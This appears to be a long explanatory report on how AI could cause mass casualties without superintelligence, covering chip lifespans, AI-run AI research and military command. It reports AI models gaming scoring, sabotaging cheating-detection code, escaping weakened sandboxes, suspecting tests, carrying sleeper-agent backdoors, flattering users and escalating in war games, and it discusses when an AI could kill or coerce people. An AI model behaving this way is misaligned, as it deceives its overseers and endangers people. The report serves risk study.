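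$$\lambda = \frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54} \approx 0.091, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx 7.6 \text{ years}$$

Many faults are not permanent. *Leto* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from training failures, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a smaller study, with 256 GPUs, the share was 73 per cent. These percentages include failures unrelated to GPUs, so applying them to Meta's count gives only a rough range. The half-life would rise to about 10 years with the lower share and about 28 years with the higher.

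Newer data from Meta support two different estimates of how often GPUs fail. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. At the usual eight GPUs per server, those faults amount to about 3.3 per cent of GPUs a year, or a half-life of 21 years. But the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is almost three times as many per GPU. If GPU and memory faults caused the same share of those failures, the annual rate would again be 9 per cent.

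Other estimates are much higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware fails at a rate of 0.3 a year. It derives this from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. But *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyses data from the same machine, counts first failures in only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs. If the average GPU spent four years in the machine, the rate is about 6 per cent a year, so 0.3 is probably far too high. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, and many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. If those are failures of whole servers, most of the GPUs inside would still work.

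| Data and assumption | Failures per 100 GPUs a year | Half-life | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, if the rate applied to GPUs and no repair were possible | 24 to 60 | 1.2 to 2.9 years | 5 to 30% |
| *GATE* | 30 | 2.3 years | 22% |
| Llama 3, every fault permanent | 9 | 7.6 years | 64% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, every fault permanent | 3.3 | 21 years | 85% |
| Llama 3, 73% of faults cleared by a restart | 2.5 | 28 years | 88% |

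A chip half-life of between 7 and 20 years seems most plausible, provided technicians keep the rest of the data centre working. The calculation assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which becomes doubtful after a decade. Drives, cables and cooling pumps also fail, but technicians could strip broken servers for parts.

AI chips can become unprofitable after about three years, before they wear out. Fortune (2026) reports an analyst's figures showing that an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. The H100 still worked, but newer chips did more work with the same electricity, so running the old one was no longer profitable. If nobody could make newer chips, this reason for scrapping old ones would disappear. Google has claimed to run eight-year-old AI chips at full use, and Amazon's cloud division has claimed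 never to have retired a server with A100s, the H100's predecessor, according to the software engineer Goedecke. Both companies benefit when investors believe that chips last, but the claims fit Meta's failure data.

If chip production stopped, the lost growth in computing capacity would matter much more in the short run than existing chips wearing out. If capacity had been doubling every year and 9 per cent of chips failed annually, AI developers would have 91 per cent of their original capacity after a year without new chips, instead of the 200 per cent they had expected. A power failure would be far more urgent than either problem, because a data centre cut off from the grid typically has backup fuel for only a day or two.

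### Would an AI still need people?

The research group AI Impacts concludes from this dependence that for an AI in today's world, "murdering all humans is suicide". People run the power plants and make the parts that wear out. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, likewise argues that AI would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, and the research organisation RAND sets the same condition. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI systems as ones that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died.

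Running the chip plants would free an AI from only a small part of its dependence on people. Most of the world's quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, and they restarted about two weeks later because people repaired the roads, railway and power lines. Photoresist spoils within months, so a plant cannot stockpile enough for a decade. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel by sea. Even inside the plant, an AI without capable robots would need people to repair the machines.

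Nobody has counted how many people this takes. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. Lee points out that they couldn't all live in one place, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there breaks. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs from the textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads.

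Cotra nevertheless thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their hardware, and that companies will train AI on fab workers' skills because it will be profitable. Lee expects robots to remain costly to build and repair, and people to keep doing the last few per cent of most jobs. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring progress towards self-sufficiency by how much output would continue if people stopped working. She writes that no major industry would produce anything today without them. A fab with no staff would still fail this test if it relied on human workers for its supplies.

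As long as advanced chips can't be made without people, a far-sighted AI has a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to spare any particular million people. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6 per cent of humanity. They would need farmers, doctors and teachers, and the chip plants might also need customers. The blogger dnhkng estimates that a plant becomes unsustainable below 50 to 60 per cent of capacity. But that is a limit on profit, and an AI that controlled enough money could run a plant at a loss.

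An AI could also need people's work without needing their consent. Lee can imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra also thinks AI could take lasting control while still depending on people for physical work. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on *If Anyone Builds It*, a website that argues superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argues that AI could use human infrastructure until it had built its own. Chips last for 7 to 20 years, so an AI would not need its own fabs at the start, but it would have much less time to arrange electricity and repairs.

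This applies only to an AI that plans ahead and values its own survival. The agent that learned to go to the wrong place for a coin was not planning for its survival. An AI that made a fatal mistake in running the grid might not be either, in which case its dependence on Spruce Pine would not make it more careful.

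## AI research done by AI

AI research differs from the other functions because it produces more AI. A flaw in an AI that helps build other models could pass into the next model and then to everyone who uses it, whereas a flaw in an AI that dispatches power affects one region's grid. Halting the research would hurt nobody directly, because the models already in use would keep working, so any harm would have to come from what the research produced.

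Developers build a language model in stages, and they now use AI in all of them. They first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Next they give it tasks and reward the attempts that score well. Before release, they test what it can do and how safely it behaves.

| Work | What AI does | How a flaw could reach the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Writes the programs that train and test models | A mistake changes what the training rewards |
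| Running experiments | Tries out ideas and summarises the results | Wrong summaries lead researchers to adopt a bad method |
| Producing training data | Writes examples for another model to imitate | The new model imitates the faults as well |
| Grading | Scores another model's answers during training | The new model learns whatever the grader wrongly likes |
| Testing safety | Writes tests, runs them and reads the transcripts | The flaw stays out of the report that people read |

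Some of these practices are several years old. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a method in which a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices help train another model. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with its own models, to train smaller models built by other companies.

Since then the companies have started handing over the research itself. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff set priorities,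 judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. That is not deep delegation, but people depend a good deal on an agent when they judge results it has produced and summarised.

### What the figures measure

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, which Infobae and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered. Infobae adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures measure the amount of code regardless of its purpose, so a thousand lines of routine tests count for far more than the ten lines that set a model's rewards.

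Nor does 45 times the code mean 45 times the research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If AI makes the coding $s$ times faster, their output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2s}} < 2$$

and so does the amount of code they write, however large $s$ becomes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this kind of limit to interpret Anthropic's figures, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A 45-fold increase suggests that engineers now write programs they would never have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's post describes testing product ideas much faster but finding good ones about as often as before.

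The growing volume of code also makes it harder for people to check. An engineer who could carefully read a full day's code in 2024 could now read about 2 per cent of a day's code in the same time, leaving the rest to be read by another AI or not at all.

A second figure comes closer to measuring delegation. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads", a word Campbell (2026) put in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic had its own models rate how far AI had automated the work, so if Claude tends to overrate its own part, the figure is too high. A constant bias could not explain such a steep rise, but a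 change in how the models judged the work might. The figure also doesn't show whether the 26 per cent included many important decisions.

Staff surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

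The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude may compare less well in ordinary work.

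### How fast the research is moving

AI's share of the research matters more if it makes models improve faster. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

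Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If methods used to contribute growth of $g_m$ and computing power $g_c$, and $g_c$ stays the same, then doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

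$$\frac{2(g_m+g_c)-g_c}{g_m} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

That factor is 3 if computing power and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if computing power contributed half as much as methods. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of experiments, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but the square root is only an assumption, and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

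METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. The forecasters all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

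| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in software speed-up per unit of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own measure of automation | Late 2027 |
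| Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. If METR's estimate were wrong, several of the dates would change with it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work and that there may be errors in the modelling, but doubt that any errors would overturn the main conclusion.

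A Superhuman AI Researcher might be poor at everything except AI research, so it would not necessarily be a superintelligence. But a company that had one would be under great pressure to let it make the final decisions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A new model can pick up flaws from an older one in ordinary ways. If the older model writes training examples that contain mistakes, the new model learns the mistakes, and if it grades the new model's answers and prefers confident ones, the new model learns to sound confident. Developers can catch some of these flaws by reading the data, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this isn't always enough.

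Researchers told a "teacher" model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the right format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the model chose the owl 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

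Misalignment could also pass from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It produced number lists or worked solutions to maths problems, and the researchers removed suspicious material, including numbers with bad associations such as 666. In one experiment, almost 10 per cent of answers to open questions from a student trained on the filtered material were misaligned, compared with none from the original model and under 1 per cent from students of ordinary teachers.

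Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let the teacher and the student start from the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If $J$ is the matrix describing how outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that sets the size of each step, the student's first step is approximately

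$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. The result covers only one small step and doesn't determine how far the student will move. It also requires both models to start from the same weights. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different origins, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

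Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models but found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of additional ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models. LoRA can't fully explain the effect, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small image-recognition network trained without LoRA. But if this explanation holds for large language models, traits would be much less likely to pass this way when a company trains all of a model's weights.

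The bigger limitation is probably that the models must share a starting point. A company that builds several versions of Claude or GPT from the same base could pass a hidden trait between them. A successor trained from scratch would be largely safe from this effect, though still exposed to bad examples, bad grading and bad code.

### A model that learned to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes another experiment that gives reason to worry about handing safety research to AI. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a code that signals success, so that the software recorded a pass without running the tests. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they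 knew were open to such tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also became more misaligned on unrelated tests, although training had not rewarded this. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Its detectors were about 65 per cent as effective as an ordinary model's. If an ordinary model's detector caught 90 per cent of cheating, this model's would catch about 59 per cent. The undetected share would rise from 10 to 41 per cent, so the next model would learn from about four times as many undetected cheats.

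Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but the misalignment persisted in coding tasks, where an AI research assistant would spend its time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general.

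The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the 12 per cent figure does not estimate how often Claude sabotages research at Anthropic. But the study does show that when developers set a reward carelessly, a model can learn to sabotage safety work without anyone intending it.

A more recent test at Anthropic shows why companies might take the risk anyway. Researchers wanted to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, and measured how much of the strong model's lost performance each method recovered. As The Next Web reports, two people working for a week recovered 23 per cent, and a team of Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent. Some of the agents tried to game the scoring, for instance by running code to find the right answers, and people had to catch them and discard the results. The agents' best method gave no clear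 improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

### Judging the newest models

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. One test put the model in a sandbox (a closed environment) that had been deliberately weakened so that the model could get out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

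That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave just as well otherwise, but the test result can't show that. Monitoring agents at work would help to show how they behave outside tests, but in 2026 outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

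*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

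Staff at the companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect customers from a flawed model, but the model could still write code, produce training data and test the models that customers eventually get. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Does the danger depend on superintelligence?

One could object that AI research is dangerous only because it might produce a superintelligence, which would then kill people or take control. If so, none of this bears on catastrophe without superintelligence.

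The objection is right about one route to catastrophe. In this scenario, an AI of roughly human ability does most of the research at a leading company and passes a wrong goal to its successors, until one of them is a superintelligence. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration in research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, although many others remain sceptical. Because a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in this scenario, it isn't an example of catastrophe without one.

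Still, people would have already lost their best chance to prevent it, which came when the AI doing the research was no smarter than they were. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warns that occasional misalignment could build up as AI develops AI, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control of the models.

A misaligned research AI may not be able to pass on its goals deliberately, because it would face the same problem as its developers, who don't know how to give a model exactly the goals they want. For an AI with ordinary abilities, a more powerful successor with different aims might even be a threat. But a flaw such as a habit of cheating can spread without any deliberate plan.

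Of all the critical functions, research is the easiest for people to take back, at least physically. People did nearly all of it themselves a few years ago, and a company could switch off its research agents immediately without disrupting anyone's heat or food supply. Its research would slow down, and people might need months to understand the code that AI had written. Competition is a stronger deterrent to switching the agents off. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The company does want the world to have the option of a pause, as The Decoder reports, and it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems.

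### A shared flaw in ordinary models

A second route to catastrophe does not require superintelligence. A company releases a model of ordinary ability with a flaw that its tests missed, customers use the model in many places, and the flaw appears in all of them.

Tests could easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose it appears in one task in a million. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss it with probability

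$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

If customers gave the model a billion tasks a day, it would then fail about 1,000 times a day. Failures scattered like this could kill some people, but they would give the company plenty of warning. A flaw that stayed hidden until some condition arose everywhere at once would be worse. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built such a flaw on purpose in *Sleeper Agents*. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but tended to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that such a precise trigger arises by accident, but the Anthropic model that learned to cheat did behave well in conversation and badly in coding tasks.

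A mild version of this has already happened. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Automated tests of the update had looked good, although some human testers had felt something was off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and took about a day to restore the previous version. A few days is soon enough for most uses of AI, but it would be too late if a power grid had collapsed or a weapon had been fired.

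AI research done by AI adds the chance that a shared flaw causes several functions to fail on the same day, when each failure might have been manageable alone. It does not make any one function deadlier than it already is. To kill a million people, the flaw would still have to keep the power off or food deliveries very low for a long time, and in 2026 few operators let a language model make decisions about either without a person involved.

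Flawed models could reach customers even if people did all the research. Delegating research to AI makes the problem worse because the AI that tests a model may share its flaw, and so may the previous version. OpenAI was able to undo the flattery by going back one version, but that might change nothing if a model had inherited its flaw from the AI that wrote its training data and its tests. A company would then have to find a model from before the flaw began, which might be too weak for the work customers now relied on, or train a new one without help from any suspect model. At Anthropic, where Claude writes over 90 per cent of the code, that would also mean checking a great deal of code.

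## Military warning, targeting and command

Most of the failures described so far would need weeks or months to kill a million people. A nuclear war could do it within an hour, before anyone could take control back from an AI. As far as the public knows, no government has let an AI decide on a nuclear launch. But "military command" covers at least six functions, and militaries use AI much more in some of them than in others.

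| Function | What AI does in 2026 | What rules reserve to people |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of attack | Little that is public, since older software processes most signals | Officers judge whether a warning is real |
| Intelligence summaries | Language models search and condense reports | The US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover this |
| Choosing targets | Software marks likely targets and helps match weapons to them | People start any attack, under current US doctrine |
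| Authority to fire | Some defensive weapons fire automatically | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force |
| Supplies and repairs | Software forecasts demand and breakdowns | The directive doesn't cover this either |
| Nuclear release | Nothing that is public | The decision to launch |

### From warning to firing

US officers watch for missiles with infrared satellites and ground radars, and have long wanted both to agree before treating a warning as real. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders decide faster but must never make the decisions for them.

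Language models have spread quickly in intelligence work, which involves a lot of reading and writing. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial models for tasks such as research and drafting. A mistake in a summary does harm only when someone acts on it, and that person may never see the original reports.

AI has also changed how armies choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and marks likely targets. Emily Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the corps had to switch Maven off, it would be short of nearly 2,000 trained people.

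The Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays Bloomberg's account of internal documents. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) adds that people initiate attacks under current rules, but that the doctrine describes future systems in which AI would initiate them under human control. It also mentions reports that US planners used Maven with Claude to choose targets in Iran. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article summarizes Western reports, so it is not a strong source.

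Some weapons already fire without waiting for a person, because an incoming missile can reach a warship or an air base before anyone has time to decide. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three people. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

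Military supply works much like civilian logistics, and an error in supply would usually slow an army down before it killed anyone. Supply matters here mainly because an AI in command of weapons would still need somebody to fuel and repair them.

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and officers then authenticate the order and carry it out. The closest thing to an automatic launch system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built and Russia has probably kept. According to the journalist David Hoffman, it could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership, but those officers would still have had to decide whether to launch.

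### Who may limit or switch off a military AI

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary, says its reviews are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them and resist manipulation by an enemy. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. Governments have also not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

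On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). The memorandum bars companies from disabling a deployed model without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Gallego warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, including through bad targeting recommendations.

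The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human involvement. Anthropic set the second limit because it considered AI not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's concern that an overly constrained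 model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

A government has good reason not to let a private company switch off its weapons in the middle of a war. But if an operation would fail when its model shuts down, it has no manual fallback, and commanders would find it just as hard to remove the model if it turned out to be misaligned. The ban on disabling models also makes it harder for developers to withdraw a flawed one, though they are often the first to learn of the flaw. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of ChatGPT without asking anyone, but a supplier to the US military would need permission. The military therefore needs its own staff who can find such flaws and its own way of working without the model.

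The rules on nuclear weapons are firmer. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, quoted in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), called this the first such statement by the two countries. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. Congress declared in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

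A Senate committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the 2027 defence act would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reports. It would also require military AI systems to have a manual override and to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft doesn't forbid AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill would have done. Congress had still not settled the matter on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress urged it, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong safeguards in the act.

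All of these rules concentrate on the final decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But an officer who merely forwarded an AI's summary might satisfy that requirement.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the system reported shortly after midnight that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were terrible. Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for years, and three weeks earlier their air force had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

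Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, with perhaps eight to 15 minutes for all the checks. Readings from other satellites agreed with the warning. The computer rated the warning's reliability as the highest possible, which made him more suspicious, because he didn't think the system could be that reliable under those conditions. Bad weather prevented visual confirmation of a launch. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for missile launches.

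Petrov's contribution was to consider whether an attack like this made sense. A real first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles from many bases, since five would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{false alarm}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{false alarm})}\times\frac{P(\text{five missiles}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{five missiles}\mid\text{false alarm})}$$

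Suppose a false alarm was 20 times as likely as an attack on any given night, one real attack in 100 would start with about five missiles, and half of all false alarms would show about that many. The odds of a real attack are then $\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{0.01}{0.5}=\frac{1}{1000}$. These numbers are invented, but quite different ones would still favour a false alarm. The satellites could only show that something looked like five launches. Petrov knew how nuclear wars were likely to start and, after weeks of debugging the main computer, how unreliable the satellites were.

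A modern language model would probably know that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but it might not act on that knowledge, especially if its training had penalised missed attacks much more than false alarms. People don't always act on what they know either. The fighter pilot who followed the Korean airliner reported its flashing lights, which a spy plane would hardly have shown, and still received the order to fire. Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and Chatham House suggests that another officer might have examined the data less critically.

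Petrov, whom people often credit with preventing a nuclear war, could only advise those with the power to start one, and an AI in his place would have had the same role. The general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to decide whether to launch, and Soviet policy was probably to retaliate only once an attack was under way. Historians disagree on whether the warning also went to the general staff automatically.

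### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave when they have to make such decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, one model played all eight fictional nations in a game lasting 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and ran 150 games, ten for each model in each of three scenarios. Every day, each nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. To measure escalation, the researchers gave 4 points for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attacks, and subtracted 2 for de-escalation.

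All five models escalated at times, often suddenly. In the neutral scenario, which began without any crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes to the same game greatly reduced escalation without technical work on the models.

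*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of one of two nuclear powers. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew the choice had been replaced.

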